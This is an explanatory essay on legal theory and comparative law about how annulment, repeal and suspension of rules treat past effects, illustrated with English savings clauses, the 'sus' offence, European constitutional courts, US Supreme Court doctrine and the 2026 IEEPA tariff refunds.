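# Annulment, repeal and suspension: three ways of removing a rule, and what happens to its past effects

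## What are the three ways of removing a rule?

A legal system can put a rule out of operation by annulment, repeal or suspension. Annulment removes a rule and the effects it has already produced, as if it had never applied. Repeal, which some legal systems call abrogation, removes a rule for the future and normally leaves its past effects standing. Suspension stops a rule for a time, after which the rule is due to operate again.

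The distinction matters because people act on rules while they are in force. By the time a court or parliament removes a rule, people have paid taxes or obtained permits under it, and others may have signed leases because of those permits. Similar problems arise when a contract turns out to be void, when a public office withdraws a decision, and when a person withdraws an instruction on which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) has already acted.

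### Four questions

Four questions distinguish annulment, repeal and suspension: whether the rule governs new cases, whether its past effects stand, whether it comes back by itself, and whether the authority acted because the rule was defective or because the authority changed its mind.

Annulment and repeal both stop a rule from applying to later events, and suspension does so for as long as it lasts. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, a survey of logical models of changing law, point out that a repealed rule may still apply to facts from before the repeal. A judge may therefore apply a repealed rule in a lawsuit brought after the repeal, if the facts came before it.

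Past effects are more complicated, because one effect often leads to another. For example, one rule gives someone a status, another attaches a right to that status, and the person uses the right. Everything that results from the first rule, directly or through other rules, is a derived effect of it. Governatori and Rotolo's *Changing Legal Systems* (2008), which models legal change in formal logic, describes annulment as blocking all of a rule's legal effects, whenever they arose. Repeal usually leaves intact the effects obtained before the change, and legislatures often ensure this with a savings clause (a provision preserving rights and proceedings under the old rule).

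Only a suspended rule can return without being enacted again. The suspending act may fix the date of return or link it to an event, such as a treaty's entry into force. *FrameNet model of the suspension of norms* (Palmirani, Ceci and colleagues, 2011) defines suspension as an interruption of a legal text's efficacy for a given period, but also includes suspensions *sine die*, which have no end date. Such a suspension can look like a repeal for years, and it lasts until someone ends it.

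A court that annuls a rule has normally found a defect in it. Maranhão and colleagues list the usual ones: the rule came from the wrong source or from a body without authority, the lawmaker did not follow the procedure, or the content conflicts with a higher rule. Repeal needs no defect; a parliament may drop a sound rule because it now prefers another policy. Suspension normally involves no verdict on the rule. Palmirani and colleagues say it is commonly used when an urgent and complicated subject calls for a temporary arrangement, or when people need time to adapt to new provisions.

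The reason for removing a rule and the treatment of its past effects usually go together, but they don't have to. A court that finds a defect may treat the rule as invalid from its beginning or only from the day of the ruling. According to Maranhão and colleagues, this depends on how serious the defect is. If the rule is invalid only from the day of the ruling, it has been removed because of a defect, as in an annulment, but its past effects remain, as in a repeal. A legislature can also cancel a rule's past effects without any court having found a defect. When the reason and the effects point to different kinds of removal, the treatment of past effects is the better guide, because that is what changes anyone's legal position. The reason mostly explains the authority's choice.

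### Validity, force and efficacy

A rule can belong to the legal system before it does anything, and it can go on doing something after it has left. Lawyers therefore keep several periods apart. Validity is a rule's membership of the legal system. Force is the period in which one can use the rule to draw legal conclusions. Efficacy is the period in which the rule produces its legal effects. (Legal philosophers also speak of efficacy when they ask whether people in fact obey a rule, which is a different matter.)

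These dates can differ widely within a single statute, as in the Italian budget law for 2018, an example from *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021). Italy enacted the law on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph was in force from that day but applied only from 1 January 2019. Another gave certain tax effects to cases going back to December 2017, before the law was in force. Tamargo and colleagues therefore add another date, the time at which the effects hold.

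Repeal ends a rule's validity from some date onwards, but the rule keeps some efficacy if courts still apply it to old facts. Suspension interrupts a rule's efficacy and leaves it valid. Annulment in its full form removes both validity and efficacy from the start. The legal theorist Carpentier considers it basically sound to conclude from repeal and suspension that membership of the legal system is neither sufficient nor necessary for a rule to be applicable.

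Three Latin phrases describe when a removal takes effect. *Ex tunc*, "from then", means from the time the rule was made. *Ex nunc*, "from now", means from the time of the removal. *Pro futuro* means from a later date set in the decision. Suppose a court rules on 1 April against a rule made on 1 March. The removal takes effect from 1 March if the ruling is ex tunc and from 1 April if it is ex nunc. A pro futuro ruling might keep the rule in force until October so that parliament can replace it. Annulment as defined above is ex tunc. Repeal is normally ex nunc, or pro futuro if the repealing act specifies a later date.

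### The market licence

Suppose a town makes a rule that, from 1 March, anyone who pays 100 euros receives a market licence. Another rule allows licence holders to rent a stall, and a third allows veterans to rent one with or without a licence. Dana pays on 10 March and rents a stall on 20 March. On 1 April the town or a court removes the licence rule and leaves the other two as they are.

The outcome depends on whether a licence lasts until something ends it or holds only while its conditions do. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes these two kinds of effect. A duty to pay for the damage after a car crash continues until the driver has paid, whereas a duty not to speak loudly in church binds only people who are in the church. The table is based on the assumption that a market licence lasts until something ends it. If it held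 only while the licence rule did, even an ordinary repeal would leave Dana without a licence in April.

| What happens on 1 April | The March rental, judged in April | Renting a stall in April | If Dana is also a veteran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment of the licence rule | No legal basis: in law, Dana never had a licence | Not allowed | Allowed in both months under the veterans' rule, though Dana still has no licence |
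| Repeal of the licence rule | Stands | Allowed, because Dana's licence survives | No difference |
| Suspension of the licence rule | Stands | Allowed, because Dana's licence survives | No difference |
| Suspension of the licences themselves | Stands | Not allowed until the suspension ends | Allowed under the veterans' rule |

On 20 March, Dana's rental was in order because nobody had yet removed the rule. Annulment later changes the assessment of that day. Whether Dana had a licence on 20 March should therefore be answered yes if someone asks in March, but no if someone asks in April, after the annulment. Logicians represent this difference with two time-lines.

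In April, repealing the licence rule has the same effect on Dana as suspending it. A newcomer who wants to pay 100 euros for a licence can't get one that month in either case. But the newcomer can get one once a suspension ends, whereas after a repeal the town would have to make a new rule first.

Suspending the rule that creates licences is also different from suspending the licences themselves. If the town suspends the rule, newcomers can't get licences, but Dana can keep trading. If it suspends the licences instead, Dana and every other holder must stop using them, but the rule still applies. A newcomer can still pay for a licence in April, though the wording of the order determines whether it can be used at once. When the suspension ends, Dana can use the old licence again without paying a second time. A notice that the town has "suspended market licensing" could mean either kind of suspension,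 and a stallholder would have to read the order to find out which.

Veteran status gives Dana independent support, which is a second ground for the same effect that survives when the original ground is removed. Governatori and Rotolo include a case of this kind in the second part of their paper, where annulling one rule undoes a chain of conclusions but spares the conclusion that an unrelated rule also supports. The protection extends only to what the other rule covers. If licence holders also had a vote on the market's opening hours, Dana, as a veteran, would keep the stall after an annulment but lose the vote.

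### Roman words and local meanings

Roman lawyers had separate verbs for different changes to a statute. In a short manual attributed to the jurist Ulpian, *abrogare* means to remove an earlier law, *derogare* to remove part of it, *subrogare* to add something to it and *obrogare* to change something in it. None of these definitions covers what happens to the law's past effects. *Revisione ed integrazione dei Fontes Iuris Romani Anteiustiniani (FIRA)* (Purpura, 2012) includes a recent edition of the manual.

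Modern usage is less consistent. An entry at New Advent, a Catholic reference site, explains that derogation is strictly the partial revocation of a law, but people also use the word loosely for complete abolition. An example is the maxim *lex posterior derogat priori*, by which a later law displaces an earlier one. Researchers also disagree about annulment. Governatori and Rotolo treat it as a removal that makes a rule invalid. Maranhão and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for acts that cancel the effects of a valid rule, so they classify it as a matter of efficacy. They add that practice varies between jurisdictions, particularly between common-law and statute-based systems.

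Legislatures are no more consistent. Palmirani and colleagues studied about 29,000 Italian legal documents from 2005 to 2009 and found that lawmakers sometimes wrote "force" or "validity" when they meant efficacy. The verb in a statute or judgment is therefore weak evidence of what a removal does, and the provisions on dates and existing rights are more reliable.

### Partial removal

An authority can also remove a rule in part, most simply by striking out one article of a statute and keeping the rest, but also by narrowing what the rule covers. Maranhão and colleagues discuss a 1998 Brazilian law that made authors' moral rights inapplicable to software. These are personal rights, such as the right to withdraw a work from distribution. Programmers kept the rights to have their authorship acknowledged and to oppose unauthorised changes that may harm their reputation. The ordinary rules continued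 to apply to other kinds of work.

Narrowing of this sort is easy to mistake for suspension. Palmirani and colleagues note that Italian statutes use the same phrase for both, *non si applicano* ("shall not apply"). An exception limits whom or what a rule covers, for instance by excluding one region or trade, and need not end, whereas suspension interrupts the rule's operation for a time. The researchers concede that borderline texts are hard for both people and software to classify.

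Removal may also apply only to some people. According to New Advent, a dispensation releases particular people from a law without changing the law. A court's finding that a rule is invalid may likewise apply to everyone or only to one legal relationship, in which case the rule can still bind other people.

The hardest partial removals concern the past. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 rule that defines anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as a needy person, and another rule that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals the definition, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros, and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Jurists may argue that a tenant who earns 4,000 euros should keep the housing obtained under the old definition, but that the old status of "needy person" should not carry over into 2007, because it would make the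 tenant eligible for medical aid meant for people below the new threshold. The old definition's indirect effect, the housing, then survives, while its direct effect, the status, stops. In other cases jurists might want the opposite.

Some past effects of a rule can be blocked by a repeal, though Italian law, for example, prohibits retroactive repeals. According to the legal scholarship on which Governatori and Rotolo rely, a repeal can never block all of them, because it would then be an annulment. In the market example, the town could let Dana keep the stall rented on 20 March but declare that licences bought in March give no right to rent another one.

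## What does an ordinary repeal leave standing?

English courts once gave repeal almost the same effect as annulment, even when nobody had found a defect in the statute. In *Kay v Goodwin* (1830), the judge said that repeal obliterates a statute as completely as if Parliament had never passed it. The only exception was for lawsuits "commenced, prosecuted and concluded" while the statute was law. An American court quoted the judgment decades later in *Dillon v. Linder*.

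The results could be odd. In 1829, when only traders could go bankrupt, the court in *Surtees v Ellison* held that evidence of trading which had stopped before a new bankruptcy statute took effect could not support bankruptcy proceedings begun after that date. The old statute had been repealed and the new one did not apply to earlier trading, so a trader who had retired before the change escaped both. The judge, Lord Tenterden, made an exception for anything the repealing statute itself preserved, in a passage that the New York Supreme Court quoted in *Butler v Palmer*.

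American courts applied the rule just as broadly. In 1860 the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that if the legislature repealed a penal statute after the verdict but before judgment, or while an appeal was pending, no court could then pronounce any judgment. It said the consequences were the same in civil cases. In *Dillon v. Linder* the limit was a "vested right", meaning one so settled that a repeal can't take it away. A claim that existed only because of the statute was lost if it had not yet become such a right.

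### How savings clauses reversed the rule

Parliament could avoid these results by adding a savings clause to each repeal. The *Vagrancy Act 1824* repealed the earlier provisions on vagrants "except only as to any Offence committed before the passing of this Act". By 1876 the clauses had grown into lists. The *Statute Law Revision (Substituted Enactments) Act, 1876* preserved anything "duly done or suffered" under the old statutes, the penalties for breaking them, and the proceedings to enforce those penalties. But if a drafter forgot the clause, offenders and debtors could go free.

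A general savings statute supplies the clause automatically. In Britain, section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* does this whenever an Act repeals an enactment, "unless the contrary intention appears". To see how the section's five items work, suppose Parliament had created Dana's market licence by statute and repealed that statute on 1 April.

- **Item (a):** the repeal does not revive anything that was not in force or did not exist when it took effect. If the licence statute had replaced an older ban on street trading, the ban would not come back. (Section 15 has a matching rule for the repeal of a repealing statute.)
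- **Item (b):** the repeal does not affect the statute's previous operation, or anything duly done or suffered under it. Dana's March rental remains a lawful rental.
- **Item (c):** rights, privileges, obligations and liabilities survive if someone acquired or incurred them under the statute. Dana keeps the licence, and a trader who still owes the fee has to pay it.
- **Item (d):** penalties survive for offences against the statute. Someone who ran a stall without a licence in March is still liable to a fine.
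- **Item (e):** investigations, legal proceedings and remedies concerning any of these rights, duties or penalties survive too. Inspectors can look into the March offence in May, and a court can impose the fine "as if the repealing Act had not been passed".

Section 16 protects what a person has already acquired, so under item (c) courts must still decide when a person acquired a right, a question the older cases also raised. For example, if a trader paid on 31 March but the office had not yet issued the licence, a court would have to decide whether the trader had acquired a right or only a hope of one.

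The American federal rule is worded more narrowly than the British one. Section 109 of Title 1 of the United States Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), preserves any "penalty, forfeiture, or liability" but does not mention rights or privileges. For a different result, the repealing Act must "expressly provide" for it, whereas in Britain a contrary intention need only appear. Both provisions treat the expiry of a temporary statute the same way as a repeal.

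All of these rules rest on a pretence. Under *Kay v Goodwin*, courts pretended that the repealed statute had never existed. When they deal with old facts, they pretend under section 16 that the repeal has not happened, and under section 109 that the old statute is still in force. The idea of repeal does not favour any one of these pretences. Lawmakers chose the later ones because they are more convenient, and now rely on them. In *Criminal Repeals*, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that section 16(1) makes much of the work of clearing out old statutes possible. Without it, every repeal of an apparently obsolete provision might disturb somebody's rights.

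### One offence under both rules

The Vagrancy Act 1824 later provided the test case. Section 4 contained an offence concerning "suspected persons", known as "sus", which police forces valued because it let them step in before a theft or other crime. According to Hansard (1981), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister responsible accepted that police found it useful but said it had become "so widely mistrusted" that it should go. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, wholly in force by 27 August 1981, repealed it.

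Suppose police saw a man loitering on 1 August 1981 and believed he had committed the offence. What could happen to him depends on which rule about repeal applies and, under the older rule, on how quickly the courts dealt with his case.

| Stage of the case on 27 August | Under *Kay v Goodwin* | Under section 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Police have not yet charged him | They can no longer do so | They can still charge him |
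| He is awaiting trial | The case lapses | The trial goes ahead |
| A court has convicted him and his appeal is pending | The case lapses | The appeal goes ahead |
| The case is over and he has lost | The conviction stands | The conviction stands |

The High Court ruled that certain prosecutions for the defunct offence were illegal, and the Metropolitan Police appealed to the House of Lords, according to Statewatch's index of press reports (*"Sus" law illegal?*, 1991). The Law Lords ruled for the police in July 1982, holding that repeal has no retrospective effect and that cases begun before it could proceed, according to Statewatch's *Judgement on "sus" law* (1991). Section 16 also allows a prosecution to start after the repeal, which those cases did not require.

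Prosecutors usually can't charge the man under whatever replaced the old offence, because a new criminal statute normally covers only conduct after it takes effect. In *Waddington v Miah* (1974), for example, the House of Lords held that the penal provisions of the Immigration Act 1971 did not apply to anything done before 1 January 1973. If repeal also wiped out the old statute, neither statute would apply to a person who had broken the old law, just as neither applied to the retired trader in *Surtees v Ellison*.

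A clear advantage of the savings clause is that two people who did the same thing on the same day face the same law, even if one court is slower than the other. Under *Kay v Goodwin*, a defendant who expected a repeal had good reason to delay. But the clause also means that a court may punish someone for an offence that Parliament abandoned because the public no longer trusted it. This is harder to defend, and several exceptions to the clause address this or similar cases.

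### When the old rule does lapse

In criminal law, the main exception is that the accused benefits from a later, milder law (retroactivity *in mitius*). Item (d) of section 16 instead preserves the old penalty. A legislature that wants past offenders to benefit can say so in the new law. One provision in a document of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1984), removed the courts' power to imprison people for certain vagrancy offences, such as begging by displaying wounds, leaving only fines. It applied to offences committed "before as well as after" it took effect.

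If a legal system extends this principle from lighter penalties to the abolition of an offence, the man who loitered on 1 August goes free. He would also have gone free under *Kay v Goodwin*, but for a different reason. A court that applies the milder law can accept that he committed an offence at the time and still decline to punish him. The principle protects only people accused of crimes, so a debt owed under the repealed statute would remain.

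Pending claims can also lapse because the legislature meant them to. In *Hosie v Kildare County Council*, a claimant sought compensation under Irish statutes of 1919 and 1920, which a 1923 Act had repealed retrospectively. The general savings clause of the time, section 38 of the Interpretation Act 1889, would normally have protected the claim. But the Irish Supreme Court found a contrary intention in the 1923 Act "by necessary implication", reversed the High Court and rejected the claim. It applied *Kay v Goodwin* and treated the 1920 Act as obliterated in every case that had not finished while it was in force.

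The old doctrine had therefore survived the savings clause, and the judges returned to it once the clause no longer applied. *Hosie* also shows why some retroactive repeals need more justification than others. Backdating the repeal of an offence benefits the accused, but backdating the repeal of a right to compensation takes away a claim that the law had promised someone. Under section 109, Congress can extinguish an existing liability by repeal only in express words, so the people affected at least have a chance to notice.

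### Does repeal remove anything?

If a court in October 1981 could convict someone of an offence that Parliament had repealed in August, it is not obvious what the repeal had removed. The best-known answer comes from the Argentine legal theorists Alchourrón and Bulygin, whose *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico* (1976) defines a legal system as a set of rules together with everything that follows logically from them. Adding or removing a member makes a different set, so a legal system in this sense lasts only until the next enactment or repeal. On this view, French or Bolivian law is a sequence of such sets, and it remains the same legal order as long as lawyers use the same criteria to identify the rules in each set.

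On this account, repeal removes a rule from the next set of rules but leaves the earlier sets unchanged. Let A1 be English law on 1 August 1981 and A2 English law after the repeal. "Sus is an offence in A1" will always be true, even though "sus is an offence in A2" is false, because the two statements are about different systems.

This still doesn't settle which system a judge should use in October. Bulygin's work on time and validity addresses that question by separating several things that lawyers call "validity". *Derogación y después*, which follows him, lists three: a rule's membership of the system, its applicability and its binding force. Carpentier (2018), in *Validity versus Applicability*, attributes the gap between membership and applicability to other rules, which Bulygin calls norms of applicability. These determine which rules judges should apply, and may select one from outside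 the current system. For example, French choice-of-law rules can require a French judge to apply foreign law, which does not thereby become part of French law.

A savings clause works in the same way. By October 1981 the "sus" offence was no longer part of English law, but section 16 required judges to go on applying it to what people had done before the repeal. In 1830 a repeal would have removed the statute just the same, but judges would have been required not to apply it to earlier conduct. Because removal is compatible with either rule, a repeal leaves past effects standing only if another rule requires it, and a legislature can change that rule.

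Some theorists doubt that "removal" is the right word. Aguiló Regla, in *Derogación, rechazo y sistema jurídico*, points out that lawyers use "repeal" for two different operations. A lawmaker may name a provision and strike it out, or may enact a new rule that conflicts with an old one. Alchourrón and Bulygin's idea that the authority "rejects" a rule fits the first operation well enough. But in the second, nobody has identified a rule to reject, and a judge prefers the later rule because it is later.

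Schmill Ordóñez, in *La derogación y la anulación como modalidades del ámbito temporal de validez* (1996), goes further and argues that repeal removes nothing. A complete rule specifies what people must do, who must do it, where, and during what period. Lawmakers usually set the date on which a rule starts but not the date on which it ends, except in statutes such as annual budgets. On this view, repeal finishes making the rule by setting its end date, which would explain why constitutions generally require the same procedure for repealing a statute as for passing it. Schmill finds the alternative needlessly complicated because a country of eighty million people, where every purchase of a sweet creates new legal obligations, would have too many momentary systems to handle.

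His complaint about numbers is the weaker one, since Alchourrón and Bulygin count moments mainly by acts of legislation, of which there are far fewer. His point about end dates is much stronger. If the "sus" offence always had a blank for its end date, and Parliament filled in 27 August 1981, then a trial in October applies a completed rule to an event within its period, and we don't need to explain how a rule that has left the system can still have effects.

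But a single end date settles only which acts of loitering the offence covers, and leaves open whether a court may still convict anyone after that date. A rule about conduct needs one last day for the conduct and another for judgments about it. Under *Kay v Goodwin* the two days were the same, and under section 16 there is no last day for judgments. Schmill's account clarifies what a repeal does to the rule, but someone still has to choose what happens to the rule's past effects. He also treats annulment as an end date, one that depends on conditions such as a court's finding that the rule conflicts with the constitution. If the court can set that date as early as the day the rule began, it can leave no period in which the rule applied.

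## How far back does a court's annulment reach?

Two theories describe the status of an unconstitutional statute before a court rules against it. American courts traditionally held that the statute was void from the start, so it never bound anyone and the court merely announces that fact. The other theory, which comes from Hans Kelsen, the legal theorist who helped write Austria's constitution of 1920, is that the statute was voidable, meaning that it bound people until the court annulled it.

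### Void or voidable?

In *Marbury v Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic argument that an unconstitutional statute is void. If courts had to apply such a statute, the legislature could override the constitution simply by passing one. The same reasoning covers the period before a ruling. If the statute was valid until then, the state acted lawfully in punishing people under it.

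In 2019, the UK Supreme Court held that the prime minister had unlawfully advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament (to end its session). The court treated the resulting order as if it had never been made, comparing it to a blank sheet of paper. Parliament's session had therefore never ended, and its members could return. This was fairly easy because only about two weeks had passed.

Kelsen objected that somebody has to decide whether a statute is void. Until a court rules, citizens and officials may disagree, and a legal system can't let each of them act on a private opinion. If a void statute did not exist, the court would also have nothing to annul. He concluded that the ruling changes the law, much as a repeal does. Backdating that change would therefore be a kind of retroactive lawmaking, which he thought the American constitution forbids. For the sake of legal certainty, he advised that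 courts should generally annul statutes only for the future.

Kelsen's argument shows that a decision is necessary, but it doesn't settle when the decision should take effect, because a court can change the law today and backdate the change. As with backdated repeals, his objection to retroactivity is weak where the change frees people from a tax or penalty, and stronger where someone relied on the statute, for example by lending money under it.

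Marshall's argument is also incomplete, because even if a statute was void all along, a court may have good reasons not to reopen a lawsuit that ended ten years ago. Neither theory alone determines who gets money back, so the details of each legal system matter a great deal.

### Austria, Germany and Belgium

Austria follows Kelsen most closely. Under Article 140 of its constitution, an annulment takes effect at the end of the day of its publication, unless the Constitutional Court delays it by up to eighteen months. Courts continue to apply the annulled statute to earlier events unless the Constitutional Court orders otherwise. (The article also covers whether the older law returns.)

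The one important exception is the case that prompted the review. That litigant benefits from the annulment even though the facts of the case predate it, and the court gives the same treatment to other cases already pending before it when its hearing or deliberations begin. Without the exception, few people would pay for a constitutional challenge. *The Temporal Limitation of Judicial Decisions* (2013) quotes a Belgian commentator, Patrick Henry, who says that litigants who win but gain nothing must settle for having contributed to the progress of legal science.

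The exception creates some unfairness. Two people may have paid the same unconstitutional tax on the same day, but only the one who reached the court in time gets it back. The European Commission of Human Rights nevertheless accepted the Austrian approach in *X v Austria*, finding that nothing in the European Convention forbids a state from annulling a statute only for the future.

Germany starts from the opposite rule. Under section 78 of its Constitutional Court Act, the court declares an unconstitutional statute void, and German lawyers understand this as void from the beginning. Section 79 then limits the consequences for cases that are already over:

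- A person with a final criminal conviction based on the void statute can have the case reopened.
- Other final decisions stand, so someone who lost a tax case and paid can't reclaim the money as unjust enrichment.
- Nobody may enforce those decisions any longer, so someone who lost the same tax case but has not yet paid can keep the money.

The last two rules favour people who pay late over those who pay promptly, much as *Kay v Goodwin* favoured defendants who could delay their trials. The compromise is still understandable, because forcing people to pay under a void statute would be a new wrong, whereas leaving old payments alone only fails to correct an earlier one.

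The German court can also take the milder step of declaring a statute incompatible with the constitution. It often does this when a statute gives a benefit to one group and unfairly leaves out another. Voiding the statute would take the benefit from the first group without giving it to the second. A declaration of incompatibility leaves the legislature to choose a remedy, and the court can let the old rule apply in the meantime. In 2008 the court objected to an electoral rule under which a party could lose a seat by winning more votes. It left the Bundestag elected in 2005 in office, because voters and members had relied on the law.

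Belgium combines elements of both theories. A statute binds people until the Constitutional Court annuls it, as Kelsen wanted, but the annulment then applies from the statute's first day. Lavrysen and Vandaele report in *The Legal Consequences of Constitutional Court Decisions in Belgium* that the court annuls provisions in around 40% of annulment cases, though usually only small parts of a statute. By the time the court annuls a rule, it has typically applied for a year and a half to two years.

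Belgian law also goes further than German law in reopening old cases. For six months after the ruling is published, people can ask the civil, criminal or administrative court that decided their case to withdraw its judgment. In the same period, they can challenge otherwise final decisions by public offices. People can also sue the state for damages, but Belgian courts disagree about whether an annulment is enough to prove the legislature was at fault.

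The court can limit these consequences by maintaining some or all of the annulled statute's effects. According to Lavrysen and Vandaele, it does so in about a quarter of annulments, or roughly one in ten cases it hears under this procedure. The best-known recent example is the "Turteltax", a Flemish tax on every electricity user. The court annulled it in 2017 but maintained its effects for that year and earlier ones, because so many people would otherwise have reclaimed their money.

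This reasoning has the uncomfortable implication that the more people a government taxes unlawfully, the stronger its argument for keeping the money. The court requires some justification, but Lavrysen and Vandaele complain that governments often just refer to "difficulties" without specifying how many people or decisions an annulment would affect.

European Union law limits the power further. If a statute also breaches EU law, the Belgian court can normally maintain its effects only on conditions set by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2019 that court allowed a statute's effects to be maintained where annulment would seriously threaten the electricity supply. In 2020 it refused to allow this for a law requiring companies to retain telephone and internet data.

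### How American courts changed course

The strongest American statement of voidness comes from *Norton v Shelby County* (1886). A Tennessee statute had replaced a county's governing body with a board of commissioners, and the board issued bonds to pay for railway shares. Tennessee's highest court held that the board had no legal existence. The US Supreme Court agreed that an unconstitutional act is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed", so the county owed the bondholder nothing. Voidness protected the county here, though it usually protects individuals against the state.

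The Supreme Court retreated in *Chicot County Drainage District v Baxter State Bank* (1940). A federal court had approved a plan that reduced an Arkansas drainage district's debts under a bankruptcy statute. The Supreme Court then held the statute unconstitutional in a different case, and bondholders who had ignored the earlier proceedings sued for the full debt and lost. The justices called the statute's existence before the ruling an "operative fact" with consequences that a court can't always ignore. The bondholders could have challenged the statute at the time, and the judgment against them was final.

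In 1961 the US Supreme Court barred state prosecutors from using evidence from unlawful searches. Victor Linkletter, who had been convicted of burglary in Louisiana before that ruling, asked for the benefit of the new rule. In *Linkletter v Walker* (1965), the court refused. It held that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids retroactive effect, and it weighed the purpose of the new rule against the states' reliance on the old rule and the burden of new trials. The decision let American judges choose how far back a ruling reached, much as Belgian judges do.

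The justices later gave up most of that freedom. In *Harper v Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), retired federal employees sought refunds because Virginia had taxed their pensions but not those of state employees. Virginia's courts had declined to apply an earlier Supreme Court ruling against such taxes to tax years before that ruling. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule in all cases still open, regardless of when the facts occurred.

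However, *Harper* did not guarantee the pensioners a refund, because Virginia could also have cured the inequality in other ways, such as by taxing the state pensioners for the same years. A ruling that a tax was unlawful when people paid it therefore does not settle what the state must do about it. The court also still did not apply new rulings to closed cases, with exceptions mainly in criminal law. In *Montgomery v Louisiana* (2016), it required states to reopen even final sentences when a new constitutional rule denies them the power to impose the punishment.

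### Do courts erase statutes at all?

Jonathan Mitchell, a former solicitor general of Texas, argues in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (2018) that both theories misdescribe what American courts do. The US Constitution gives judges no power to cancel a statute, although lawyers speak of "striking down" one. Judges can decline to apply a statute in a lawsuit or order particular officials not to enforce it, but it remains law until the legislature repeals it. If a later court takes a different view, officials can enforce the statute again, perhaps even against people who broke it while a court order was protecting them.

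One episode gives Mitchell's view some support. In 1923 the Supreme Court held a minimum-wage law for the District of Columbia unconstitutional, and in 1937 it overruled that decision. The attorney general then advised that the law was enforceable without a new vote in Congress. That advice is hard to explain if the court had erased the statute in 1923.

The argument depends on what powers a legal system gives its judges, so it doesn't apply in Austria, Germany or Belgium, where constitutional courts have express authority to annul statutes for everyone. Mitchell himself accepts that American courts can formally set aside the rules of government agencies, because Congress gave them that power.

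Mitchell's claim about past conduct is more doubtful. Suppose the Supreme Court holds that a ban violates free speech, people publish what the ban covered, and the court changes its mind five years later. Even if the ban's text survived throughout, those people relied on a ruling of the highest court in the country. Punishing them would be unfair for the same reason it is unfair to punish someone under a new criminal statute for earlier conduct. A court's ruling is an operative fact, and people can rely on it just as they rely on a statute. Mitchell is probably right that the text stays, but it doesn't follow that anyone should be liable for what they did between the two rulings.

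### Do the systems converge?

The comparative lawyers Cappelletti and Cohen observed that the American and Austrian systems tend to converge for practical reasons. The two systems' stated defaults remain far apart. *The Temporal Limitation of Judicial Decisions* cites a 2008 survey by Friedhelm Hufen of the EU states whose courts review statutes. Annulments generally applied only to the future in 64% of these states, were retroactive in 24%, and depended on the case in the other 12%.

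Suppose a national parliament had imposed Dana's 100-euro licence fee, and the courts held the fee unconstitutional a year later. The table compares the usual outcomes if the highest court makes no special order about timing.

| Who paid or owes the fee | Germany | Austria | Belgium | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, whose case led to the ruling | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund or another adequate remedy |
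| A trader whose case is pending in a lower court | Refund | No refund | Refund | Refund or another adequate remedy |
| A trader who lost a final judgment and paid | No refund | No refund | Can ask the court to withdraw the judgment | No refund |
| A trader who lost a final judgment and has not paid | Need not pay | Still owes the fee | Can ask the court to withdraw the judgment | Normally still owes the fee |

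The systems all treat Dana the same way, and three of the four protect a judgment that the loser has already paid. They differ in how they treat the trader with a pending case, and thousands of people may be in the same position. Special orders narrow this difference, since the Austrian court can extend an annulment to the past and the Belgian court can preserve a rule's past effects. After the Turteltax ruling, for example, Belgian electricity users were no better off than Austrians would usually have been.

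The claim of convergence is therefore partly right. Courts everywhere have found ways to avoid the extreme results of their theory, but the default rule still determines who has to persuade the court. In Austria a taxpayer outside the original case needs a special order to get a refund, while in Belgium the government needs one to keep the money.

### The 2026 tariff refunds

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports during certain emergencies. Some were a response to drug trafficking. Others were a response to trade deficits and added at least 10% to goods from all trading partners, with some exemptions. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that the power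 to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly when it means to. IEEPA remained in force, but the president had never had authority under it to impose the tariffs.

The majority did not mention refunds, as Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in his dissent. He expected the refund process to be a "mess" and noted that some importers might already have passed the cost on to their customers. According to SCOTUSblog, the government had earlier promised refunds with interest to the small businesses that challenged the tariffs, and later extended the promise to others who sued in the Court of International Trade, the federal court for customs disputes.

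But most importers had not sued. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) puts the total collected on over 53 million entries (customs filings for imported goods) at more than $166 billion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, counts more than 330,000 importers.

Customs law has an equivalent of a final judgment. Some time after goods arrive, customs officials fix the duty owed, a step known as liquidation. The importer has a limited time to protest, after which the liquidation becomes final. On 4 March Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered customs to recalculate the duty on every entry that was not yet final, leaving out the IEEPA tariffs. The order was soon on hold while officials worked out a process, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Status of IEEPA Tariff Refunds Following US Supreme Court Decision*.

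Eaton meant the order to cover all importers, although the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts can't issue "universal injunctions", which protect people who are not parties to a lawsuit. In *Atmus Filtration, Inc. v. United States* (2026), he replied that *CASA* interpreted a 1789 statute and did not bind the U.S. Court of International Trade, which Congress created almost two centuries later. On 27 March he extended the refunds to entries whose liquidation was already final, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Court of International Trade Expands IEEPA Tariff Refunds*.

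U.S. Customs and Border Protection opened a repayment system called CAPE on 20 April. The agency said in its notice that importers or their brokers would file a declaration online, and that it would combine refunds and interest instead of paying for each entry separately. The first phase accepted only unliquidated entries and those liquidated within the previous 80 days. Holland & Knight's *CAPE Has Arrived* (2026) estimated that these made up about 63% of the total.

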